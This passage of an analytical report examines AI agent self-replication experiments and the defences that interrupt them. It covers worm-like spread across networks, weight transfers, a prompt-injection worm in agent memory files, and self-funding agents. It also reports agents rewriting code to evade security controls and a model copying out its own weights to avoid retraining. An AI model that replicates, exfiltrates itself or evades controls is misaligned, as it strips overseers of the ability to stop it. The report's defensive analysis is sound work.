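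Zhou and Freeman also let agents leave notes for their successors. According to 华尔街见闻, the first generation of Qwen3.5-9B agents succeeded in 45% of installations. Later generations, which had the same weights but inherited notes on earlier errors, succeeded in 61% to 84%. Giving the small model access to Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser didn't help, because it couldn't generate useful questions. Successive copies could therefore improve without training, as long as the notes are copied too.

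The full replication test used eight emulated Android devices on an isolated network. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, directed the agents. It had to find devices, get into them, transfer the much smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, start it and launch the next generation. Four of the five trials ended with a working copy on all eight devices, and the other ended with a working copy on seven. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security measures.

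GLM-5.2, which made the decisions, ran on a separate server, while the weights that spread were those of Llama 3.1. If somebody had switched off that server, the eight devices would have been left with a model that could answer questions but that nobody had shown could spread further. The devices did not yet hold a self-sufficient replicator by the stricter test, which requires that a copy can copy itself again.

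Zhou and Freeman report that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, the researchers expect them to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and expect that small replicators that carry their own weights could be possible soon afterwards. That forecast assumes that progress on the individual steps will lead to progress on the whole sequence. The rise from 6% to 81% in three releases of Claude Opus makes that assumption plausible.

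### How far the results carry over to real networks

Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that the Palisade result was an immediate threat. They said a company that monitors its network would probably notice hundreds of gigabytes moving between its machines. One expert, Watkins, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too much hardware. He was more worried about human attackers using AI than about AI roaming the internet.

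The hardware objection is strong for the largest models but weak for the ones that replicated. Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, and Air and colleagues expect models of this size to fit on high-end gaming cards too. The strength of the traffic objection depends on whether anyone monitors the traffic, which varies widely between networks.

Air and colleagues had already conceded much of this. Each of their web applications had one simple flaw, no defences, and passwords stored where real applications would rarely keep them. The agents already had their target's address. In practice, a replicator would first have to find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. The researchers consider this search the most likely bottleneck, but they didn't test it.

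Guan and colleagues also acknowledged that every machine in their office network had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, and that none ran antivirus software or any other active defence. A real network would mix a few vulnerable machines with many well-protected ones, so an agent would waste much more time. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to notice or remove, and used an unmodified model that was already outdated.

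All three studies measured only how fast an agent makes copies when nobody removes them. The replication number also depends on how long each copy lasts, which may matter more. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, while each of their copies took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If copies last 10 days, the population grows as long as each copy starts more than one other in that time. Even a much less successful worm than the one in Toronto could manage that. But if automatic defences removed each copy within an hour, most of the models in these tests could not replace them fast enough.

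### Many copies, few graphics processors

Most devices in an office can't run a useful model. In the Toronto network, 28 of the 33 machines had no GPU. A copy of the worm on one of these machines consists only of the harness and sends every question about what to do next to a copy on a machine with a GPU. Guan and colleagues built the worm this way so it could use printers, cameras and old servers to reach further into the network.

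They write that the worm has no single point of failure, because requests move automatically to another GPU machine if one disappears. This holds only while at least one GPU machine remains. If defenders removed them all, the other copies would keep running but would have no model to generate their instructions. The GPU machines are therefore a choke point within the population, much like the server that ran GLM-5.2.

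Suppose a worm has 20 copies, 3 on GPU machines and 17 on weaker devices. Cleaning three of the weaker devices leaves the other 17 copies running as before, but cleaning the three GPU machines stops all 20. Cleaning only two of the GPU machines still helps, because the last one has to process every query. If the GPUs were already at full capacity, each remaining copy would work and replicate at about a third of its earlier speed, and an R of 2 would fall to about 0.7.

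Liebig's rule, that the scarcest requirement limits growth, applies here too. Once the processors are busy, taking over more printers gives a worm more places to attack from but no more capacity to run its model. It could infect hundreds of devices without becoming much faster, so counting infected devices would overstate its strength.

The main Toronto runs couldn't test any of this. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so all the copies shared a pool of GPUs outside the simulated office. The worm never had to rely on the GPUs it captured, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it spread faster than a worm that began with only one GPU. In a separate test with GPUs physically attached to the target machines, the worm installed its own model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). If its 44% chance of taking over a machine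 also applied to machines with GPUs, about 30% of attacks on them would add a new source of inference.

Pooling weak devices, as with the television boxes, avoids the need for a GPU but makes the model depend on every device. Each box holds different layers, so every token has to pass through all 15. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available only 46% of the time. Spare boxes with duplicate layers would help, but each copy of the model would then need more devices. The test boxes shared one local network, but few homes have 15 vulnerable boxes, so a real group would usually have to span many households and send its intermediate results over slower connections.

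Even a very large population of such devices would have little computing power. The Kimwolf network consisted of more than two million hacked devices, mostly off-brand television boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, that is enough for 133,000 copies. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that all of Kimwolf's devices together would have about the computing power of 40 H100s, which are high-end data-centre processors. A company could rent that many for a few thousand dollars a day. This kind of replicator is dangerous much more because it spreads widely and is hard to remove than because of how much computing it can do.

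### How long the weights take to travel

The minimum time needed to copy a model to a new machine is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits. Copying it at 100 megabits a second takes at least 72 minutes.

| Weights | Size | 20 megabits/s (a home upload) | 100 megabits/s | 1,000 megabits/s (an office network) |
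|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | 27 minutes | 5 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters at 16 bits | 54 GB | 6 hours | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Largest model in Air and colleagues' tests | 119 GB | 13 hours | 2 hours 39 minutes | 16 minutes |

Real transfers take longer because other traffic shares the connection. The three steps from Canada to India took about 54 minutes each, including the break-in and installation. If the agent sent the full 16-bit weights, the servers must have had connections much faster than 100 megabits a second, as data-centre machines usually do.

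Finding and breaking into machines would limit a replicator's growth long before transfer time did. A copy that needs 72 minutes for each transfer could send its weights to 20 machines a day, several times as many as all copies of the Toronto worm together took over in a day. Households are a partial exception because each transfer takes six hours there, which limits a copy to four a day. But a replicator small enough to run on household devices would also have a much smaller file to send.

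Slow inference is a more serious limit there. Stanciuc reports that each copy would take a day or more to make, and Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If the population doubled every three days, one copy would become 133,000 after 17 doublings, or about 51 days. Each copy would make about 0.23 new copies a day, so defenders could shrink the population by removing the average copy within about four days. People would have time to do this, but only if somebody were responsible for it. The owner of an infected television box may never notice the infection, because the box still plays videos.

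An agent can also download public weights instead of copying them from one victim to the next, as some did in the Palisade tests without any suggestion from the researchers. The download is just as large, but it comes from a well-known website, which looks more ordinary than a transfer from another hacked machine.

### What each network defence interrupts

Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only approved connections between them. A camera, for example, may be allowed to reach the computer that stores its recordings but not the accounts department. A copy of the worm can't attack a machine it can't reach or send its weights there, and a harness on a weak device can't get instructions from a GPU machine it can't reach. Defenders don't need to know which flaw the worm will use, so segmentation is especially valuable against an attacker that invents its methods as it goes. However,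 every approved connection is a possible route for the worm, and companies tend to add more of them over time because a missing one stops somebody from working.

For an office like the one in Toronto, the most useful boundary would be around the five GPU machines. Only a few employees normally need them, so restricting access would disrupt little ordinary work. A worm that couldn't reach them would have to get its inference from outside the network, and a rule blocking unexpected outgoing connections might prevent that.

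Patching, which means installing repairs for known flaws, blocks break-ins that rely on those flaws. It used to be enough to stop a worm, because each worm exploited a fixed list of flaws. An AI worm can still use other ways in after one is repaired. The Toronto worm succeeded about as often against general weaknesses, such as default passwords and badly configured services (55%), as against flaws with a published repair (52%). Patching doesn't fix those general weaknesses. Patches also have to be installed quickly, now that an agent can use a published warning as instructions for an attack, and they don't remove a copy that is already running.

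Changing passwords and cancelling access keys, known as credential revocation, interrupts a worm's spread from one machine to the next. Copies of the Toronto worm sent every password they found to a shared store, so a password stolen on one machine could open another moments later. Revocation makes the whole store useless only if it covers everything the worm might have collected. If an administrator changes passwords one at a time from a computer that is still infected, the worm can collect the new ones too, so revocation works best after defenders have cut the infected machines off from the network. Like patching, revocation leaves running copies in place, but it can cut them off from services they used through stolen accounts.

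Traffic monitoring looks for unusual connections, and a replicator produces several kinds: scans for new targets, large transfers, and a steady exchange of questions and answers between weak devices and GPU machines. Defenders can trace an infected printer's requests to the GPU machine that answers them, which helps them find the machines that matter most. But monitoring stops a connection only if a person or an automatic rule acts on the alarm. At 100 megabits a second, a rule that cut off unexpected transfers after five gigabytes would stop a 54-gigabyte copy in under seven minutes, more than an hour before it finished. The same rule would miss a four-gigabyte model, and it would often interrupt legitimate transfers at a company that works with AI.

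| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | New targets, transfers and remote inference across the boundary | Copies on the same side of the boundary, and approved connections |
| Patching | Break-ins through known flaws | Weak passwords, bad settings and running copies |
| Credential revocation | Movement with stolen passwords and keys | Break-ins through flaws, and running copies |
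| Traffic monitoring | Nothing directly, but it can trigger a response within minutes | Small or ordinary-looking transfers |

These defences reinforce each other because a new copy has to get past all of them. Security software on an infected machine is less dependable. The Toronto agents sometimes rewrote their own code to get around local security controls, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't trust any protection within the agent's reach. They enforced containment from the computers that hosted the virtual machines. A company could do the equivalent by putting its important controls in network equipment that an infected computer can't reconfigure.

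### Durable in an office, weaker in homes

Within a single organisation, GPU machines meet most of the tests of a durable choke point. The worm needs inference, few machines can provide it, and the organisation should have a list of them. Defenders can spot the dependency from the weak devices' requests and a sudden rise in processor use. Isolating a few servers for an afternoon disrupts work much less than shutting down the whole office. Replacing those servers is slow only if the worm can't reach another vulnerable GPU machine; otherwise it might take less than an hour. The choke point also fails if the copies can get inference from outside the organisation, for example through a stolen account with a model provider.

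The same dependency helps defenders much less across the internet, because suitable machines have thousands of different owners and a worm that loses one company's servers may already be in another's. The number of targets will also grow as companies buy more GPUs and capable models get smaller. Defenders can't cut off the whole supply, but scarcity may still help them, because an agent that has to search widely for suitable machines leaves traces on many networks.

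Household devices even more clearly lack the few suppliers that a choke point needs. Millions of them are vulnerable, and their makers may have stopped issuing security updates or never issued any. Better products help only gradually. Britain's ban on weak default passwords, for example, applies to new smart devices but not to those people already own.

However, most of these devices connect through a fairly small number of internet providers. As Stanciuc notes, a provider could detect large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and it could quarantine infected customers. Cutting off a whole household's internet over one infected television box would be harsh, so the provider would ideally block only that device or its connections to other homes. It would also have to keep monitoring and blocking, since a cleaned box with the same weakness can be reinfected by any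 remaining copy of the worm.

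## Access to a model: hosted services, open weights and copied prompts

Every copy of a replicator needs a model to choose its next action. In the Toronto experiment, the printers and cameras needed a machine with a graphics processor to answer their queries. A copy can query a hosted model, run an open-weight model on a machine it controls, or run weights stolen from a developer.

| Source of the model | Who can cut the copy off | How fast | What the copy needs |
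|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | At the copy's next request, once the provider has decided to act | An account and almost any computer |
| Open-weight model | Whoever controls the machine | One machine at a time | Enough graphics memory |
| Stolen weights | Whoever controls the machine | One machine at a time | Several data-centre processors, for the strongest models |

Many companies host open-weight models for paying customers. A host can close a replicator's account, but the model's developer can't, and the replicator can get the same model from another host.

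### An agent that fits in 50 kilobytes

OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal AI agents, became very popular in early 2026. An OpenClaw agent keeps its personality, instructions and memories in a few text files and sends its prompts to whichever model its owner has chosen. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) points out that such an agent has very little to copy. The files that distinguish it from other agents take up about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of OpenClaw. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, uploading the agent would take about a second even with a megabyte of notes and history, while uploading a terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days.

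In the essay's example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it rents a server through her hosting account, installs OpenClaw, copies its files across and starts the new agent. This is harmless as long as Alice is paying attention. The essay focuses on copies that nobody supervises, which might run scams, send spam or use up other people's resources. It compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and rates it much less severe than the harm from a model that steals its own weights. But it predicts that these agents will appear sooner, because copying a few files takes little skill.

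A copy of this kind would look like any other small web application that calls a model, so the company hosting it would have little reason to notice. The model provider would see much more. Creative Collaboration's *The rise of Moltbook* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as holding a "kill switch" over OpenClaw agents, most of which used their models at the time. The two companies could see each account's usage patterns, the agent's standing instructions and the tools it called, and could stop accounts that behaved like replicators.

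Providers can't rely on their models' refusals to stop replicators. When Air and colleagues asked hosted models to hack a server and install a copy, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40. A replicator can also reword a refused request, but closing its account blocks all further requests from that account.

### Switching to another model

A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* objected that refusing an agent a model would not stop it if it could switch providers or run an open-weight model itself. The author replied that open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so the few companies with good enough models could intervene very effectively, though less so once the population of agents became diverse. This was a major reason the author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%.

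That reply dates from March 2026, and open-weight models have improved since. In February, OpenClaw's developers were recommending Claude Opus 4.5. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. This result removes much of the author's reason for reassurance, although hacking is only one kind of long task and the simulated network had no active defenders.

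Switching could even save the agent money. At the developers' list prices, one run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. Running a large model locally is much harder. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as by far the largest open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each, so a copy would need at least ten 141-gigabyte processors, costing $720 a day. An agent on a cheap server is more likely to buy access from a company that hosts an open-weight model, or to run a small one.

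The fallback doesn't have to be as good as the original model. It only has to keep R above 1. In the earlier example, each copy starts 0.4 others a day and defenders remove 0.2 per copy per day. Suppose a provider's cut-off stops every copy except the 1% that have another model available:

| New copies per day with the other model | R | Time for the survivors to regain the lost numbers |
|---|---|---|
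| 0.4 (as good as the original) | 2 | 23 days |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 46 days |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | Never; the population dies out |

Another commenter compared a partial cut-off to an unfinished course of antibiotics, since it removes the copies that rely on one provider and leaves the space to those that can switch. The comparison is a good argument for providers to act on the same day. But the commenter goes too far in concluding that defenders shouldn't use a measure unless they are reasonably sure it will stop every replicator in its niche. In the example, the cut-off removes 99% of the copies and gives defenders at least three weeks to look for the rest.

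A replicator may not need its own account either. Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open to anyone on the internet. The database held access keys for 1.5 million agents, and some private messages contained keys to other services, including OpenAI's. A copy that uses a stolen key runs in the key owner's name and at the owner's expense. The provider can cancel the key within moments, but the owner's agents then stop too until they get a new one.

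### Instructions that spread between agents

A replicator can also spread without starting new agents, by using its instructions to take over agents that other people already run. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied this danger in three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. These agents save notes and task lists in files and reread them later, so hostile instructions that get into a file can influence an agent long after it received the original message. Zha and Wang found 31 vulnerable files or other stores across the three frameworks.

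On the researchers' own test network, a single message started an infection that spread without further human action. It passed along a chain of three agents on each framework, and along another chain that crossed from one framework to the next. Infected agents also leaked private files, and an agent with few permissions got a more powerful one to carry out commands for it. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the worm's instructions every time. They are small models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may resist better. A chain of three agents is also too short to show how far such a worm would spread among strangers' agents.

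Restricting the agents' permissions helped only partly. An agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but didn't infect others. One that couldn't write files didn't stay infected, but it still passed the instructions on. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

Zha and Wang therefore designed a defence that tracks where text came from. It marks every file that outside text may have influenced, and it stops the agent from reading a marked file while the agent can do anything risky, such as sending messages or running commands. It also locks the agent's main settings, accepts only information in a fixed format into trusted memory, and withdraws risky permissions after the agent reads something from outside. The researchers proved that these rules prevent a worm from persisting, provided that the software checks every read and never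 loses a mark.

The defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one framework and did not report how much it slows an agent down. It may also be less suited to some jobs, such as answering strangers' emails. An agent doing that job reads outside text all day, so it might keep losing the permission it needs to reply.

An agent infected by a worm of this kind uses its owner's account, so a model provider that closed the account would punish the victim. The provider could instead refuse only the requests that contain the worm's instructions, but agents often summarise or reword messages before passing them on, so searching for a fixed text wouldn't be enough. If the agents in a chain use models from different companies, each company also sees only part of the chain. The operator of a shared message board may be in a better position to stop the spread, if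 its own security is sound. Outsiders could edit live posts on Moltbook, according to Fortune, so one altered post might have reached many agents.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, pass the model on, or run it on a private machine where nobody else can see what it is doing. Undoing the release would require everyone who downloaded the file to delete it.

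Meta's first LLaMA model shows how little a developer can do after its weights leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove the copies. More than three years later, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) linked to a copy on Hugging Face under an account name that isn't Meta's.

Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models links to Hugging Face for every release from LLaMA to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. A site this central has some control over new downloads. It can record which network addresses request a model, require users to log in and ask for approval, limit repeated downloads, and remove a model's page. It can also check new uploads against files it has removed, although a compressed or slightly altered version wouldn't match exactly. But it can't affect copies people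 already have, which they can share directly or through other sites.

A replicator can do the same. Some agents in the tests by Air and colleagues, most often Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, but in most of the successful runs the agent copied them from the machine it started on. If Hugging Face had refused the downloads, the agents that used it could have copied the weights that way too. The site's records might be more useful to defenders than a block, because a download to a hacked server leaves an address and a time that investigators can follow up.

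### How many months a refusal lasts

A provider that refuses to serve replicators can keep its model's abilities from them only until an open-weight model can do the same things. How long that takes depends on what one measures.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that an agent can complete.

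For hacking, the gap is somewhat longer. AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's October estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, was 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the longer figure may be a better estimate of the gap on the unfamiliar problems a replicator would face.

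A provider that refuses to serve replicators can therefore keep a new ability from them for three to ten months after the closed model's release. If the provider starts refusing later, this period is shorter by the same amount. For hacking, where the gap is 4 to 7 months, a provider that starts refusing two months after release blocks access for only 2 to 5 months.

A recent case falls within this range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models in three simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. Refusing replicators access to Mythos 5 from its first day would have kept that level of hacking skill from them for about five months.

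Replicators that run on cheap hardware have to wait longer for a comparable open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. A provider that refuses to serve replicators could therefore hold back one running on gaming cards for up to a year, even if one that could afford a data-centre machine caught up in five months.

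There is no such delay for abilities that open-weight models already have, including self-replication, at least against simple targets. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The developer's safety training does little to prevent such misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

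Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That is right about today's abilities, but it undervalues delaying the next ones by several months. AISI treats that delay as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

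### Protecting the strongest weights

Theft of the best closed model's weights would end this preparation time at once. A replicator running on the stolen weights would have that model's abilities without the provider's monitoring, and the developer could not switch it off. The thief might be an outside hacker, an employee or the model itself.

Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt, Denison and others in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after being trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control runs was 0.5%. The experimenters gave the model an easy opportunity, so they measured how often it would take its weights when it could, not whether it could get past realistic security, which the models in RepliBench could not do.

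Developers can protect weights by giving very few people access, encrypting the files wherever they are stored, and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that run the model. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025. These limits work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If each server could send out one megabit a second, enough for about 20,000 words of text each second, a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to leave through one server. That is the same as the gap Raschka measured, so an open-weight model might be just as good by the time the theft was complete. But a thief who could use 100 servers at once would need less than a day, so the developer also has to monitor the total across all servers.

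A successful thief still needs hardware to run the model. The strongest closed models probably need at least as much as the largest open-weight ones, which limits how many copies a replicator could support. Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, avoids both the theft and the need for so much hardware. A developer can prevent it only by noticing which customers are collecting answers on a large scale.

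### Durable only for the newest abilities

As a choke point, hosted models do well on the five tests when a replicator needs abilities that no open-weight model has yet. Only a few companies supply such models, and they can examine the requests they receive. Closing a replicator's own account barely affects legitimate users, though stolen keys and infected agents are harder to deal with. The main weakness is that a copy refused by one provider can switch within minutes if it already has an account with a rival. It has to wait months for an open-weight model to catch up only if every provider refuses.

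If an ordinary open-weight model is good enough, a hosted one isn't essential, so access to hosted models fails the first test for a choke point. Cutting off the copies that use a hosted model can still be worthwhile, because they may take days or weeks to recover and some never will.

Few sites distribute open weights, and their operators can see downloads, but a replicator that already has the weights doesn't need those sites. Closing them would also harm the many businesses and researchers who use open-weight models to keep data private or to study how models work. Politicians in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

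Protecting closed weights inconveniences legitimate users the least, because they need the model's answers, not its weights. Each developer can also guard its own weights without anyone else's cooperation. But this protection has to work every time, because once someone leaks the weights publicly, as happened with LLaMA, they are as hard to recall as weights the developer released on purpose.

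## Earning and spending money: banks, cards and cryptocurrency

A replicator needs money if it rents machines or pays for a hosted model, but not if it steals its machines and runs an open-weight model. To pay, it needs a payment rail, which is a system that moves money, such as a card network or a bank transfer system. Banks and card companies decide who may use their rails, but cryptocurrencies have no such gatekeeper. Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a blockchain, a public record shared by many computers, and anyone who holds the secret key to some of the money can spend it. A wallet is a program that stores these keys and uses them to make payments.

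An agent that funds itself has to earn money, receive it, hold it, sometimes convert it into another currency, and spend it. At each step, somebody may be able to identify the agent or refuse it:

| Step | With banks and cards | With cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
| Earning | A freelance marketplace can check who the seller is and withhold payment | Customers can pay the agent directly |
| Receiving | A bank or payment company opens the account and asks for a name | The agent creates its own address without applying to anyone |
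| Holding | The bank can freeze the account | Nobody can freeze a wallet whose keys only the agent holds, but some issuers can freeze their own coins |
| Converting | The bank sees the transfer | An exchange, which swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money, usually checks identity |
| Paying for compute | The card network, the bank or the cloud company can refuse | Only the seller can refuse, if it accepts cryptocurrency |

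Conventional online payment is designed for human customers. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes an imaginary entrepreneur who wants to sell a small piece of software online. Just to register a web address, he has to create an account, enter his card details and type in a code sent to his phone. An agent following the same steps would need a phone number and a card before it had earned any money.

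### Four levels of independence

The most detailed account of a self-funding agent comes from Qu and colleagues, who call an agent self-sovereign if it can sustain itself without continuing human help. They describe four levels on the way there:

- At level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts, machines and money, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
- At level 2, the agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs.
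- At level 3, it also buys new machines and starts copies on them, so its line can survive the loss of any one machine.
- At level 4, it also changes its own code and methods when prices, platforms or defences change.

An agent reaches level 2 when it breaks even over some period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Tools are outside services the agent pays to use, cloud covers servers and storage, and transactions are the fees for cryptocurrency payments. Retries are the money wasted on failed attempts. Retry costs are easy to underestimate, because an agent that completes one job in six has to recover the cost of five failures from the job that pays.

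Qu and colleagues find a choke point at level 2, where an agent may have plenty of money but still runs on one host or through one account that required an identity check. If the host shuts it down, the money stays in the wallet and nothing is left running to spend it. Defenders can therefore stop the agent without finding its money.

A level 3 agent avoids this by paying for a second machine before it loses the first. But it needs a seller that will accept its money for each new machine, so payment matters more at level 3 than at level 2. Qu and colleagues argue that central control by governments and companies would affect how common such agents are, but not whether they exist. That is probably right, but making them less common may be enough to bring R below 1.

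### One new copy every 20 days

Suppose an agent earns $60 a day. It spends $25 on inference, $3 on tools, $8 on its server, $1 on transaction fees and $3 on failed attempts, which leaves a surplus of $20. A new copy costs $400, including an advance payment for its server and some starting funds, so the agent can afford one every 20 days. If every copy did equally well and none were removed, one agent would become about 1,000 in 200 days.

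The figures are invented, but they show how sensitive growth is to small changes:

| Change | Daily surplus | Time to fund one copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 20 days |
| Costs rise by a quarter, to $50 | $10 | 40 days |
| Costs rise by half, to $60 | $0 | Never |
| A payment company holds back 10% of income for six months | $14 during that time | 29 days |
| Somebody freezes the savings once, on day 15 | $20 | 35 days |
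| Freezes happen at random, every 10 days on average | $20 | 64 days on average |

The last row assumes that each freeze takes all the agent's savings but leaves it able to pay its daily bills. If freezes occur at an average rate of f per day and the agent needs T days of uninterrupted saving, the expected wait is (e^(f·T) − 1)/f days. With a freeze every five days on average, the wait rises to about 270 days. Frequent freezes therefore delay the agent far more than occasional ones. An agent could reduce its losses by splitting its savings, and defenders could delay it further by also freezing the money for its next server bill.

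Qu and colleagues describe three ways that copies of an agent could manage money. Each copy could have its own wallet, all copies could share one with the developer, or each could keep its own and send part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the last two, which pay the developer, to appear first. Freezing a shared wallet could leave every copy unable to pay its bills, but if the wallets were separate, defenders would have to find each one.

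### What agents earn after costs

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a 2.5% success rate for agents on complete freelance projects, a figure that is now out of date. It comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

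In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score for completing freelance jobs, at 15.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The best score had risen about sixfold in eight months, and later models probably do better.

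According to The Decoder, the 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. If success didn't depend on a project's price, an agent would earn an average of $15 per attempt at the old success rate and about $95 at the new one. If each attempt cost $50 in inference, the agent would go from losing $35 per attempt to making about $45.

Real earnings would probably be lower. The test gives the agent its projects, while a freelancer has to find clients and persuade them. An agent that does bad work in five out of six attempts will also get bad reviews, and may not be paid. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests, and concluded that the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do whole jobs.

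Financial records from real agents are less encouraging. build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) publishes figures from a platform where each agent has a wallet and stops when its money runs out. In April 2026, the eight highest-spending public agents had spent a total of $51.73 in 37 days. They sold small services, such as cryptocurrency prices and website status checks. The six paid services listed on the platform had received 119 calls at one cent each, worth $1.19 in total. One agent that tracked transfers between blockchains had spent $6.96 and could have earned at most 32 cents from its 32 calls.

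On these figures, the owners' deposits were keeping the agents running, though the platform may be right that many of them earn money. These agents were also very cheap to run. build or die estimates that a busy agent on a leading model costs $200 to $2,000 a month. If it earned a cent a call, it would need at least 20,000 calls a month to break even.

A few agents have brought in much more. Qu and colleagues mention one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, before costs. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes how an AI agent known as Truth Terminal promoted a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT in 2024 until its own holdings were worth over $1 million. But it had been given its wallet and coins, and it became rich because people found it entertaining, so a thousand copies couldn't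 all attract the same attention. Qu and colleagues also note that no good benchmark yet measures an agent's revenue and costs together, so evidence of a steady profit is scarce.

### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source program that tries to put the whole cycle into practice. When somebody starts it, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet, obtains access to a cloud service and follows a first instruction from its creator. It then has to earn its keep. Its behaviour depends on its balance:

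- With enough money, it uses one of the best available models.
- When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks.
- Close to zero, it runs the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income.
- At zero, it stops.

A successful automaton rents another machine, puts money into a new wallet, writes a first instruction for its "child" and starts it. Every child receives three laws, which forbid harm and fraud even if it would otherwise run out of money. The company's service, Conway Cloud, sells machines and access to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It takes payment in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) and doesn't require a human to open an account.

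Bankless notes that Conway invented none of its main components, since wallets for agents and a way for them to pay already existed. Conway connected these components and required the agent to pay for itself, which other developers could also do.

Nancy (2026) reported in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment* that the project had more than 18,000 registered agents within days of its launch on 18 February. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), an interview with the founder, thousands were running and some used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. Tiphis, in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post written in the voice of an automaton, describes paying for a machine and a model for more than 230 hours.

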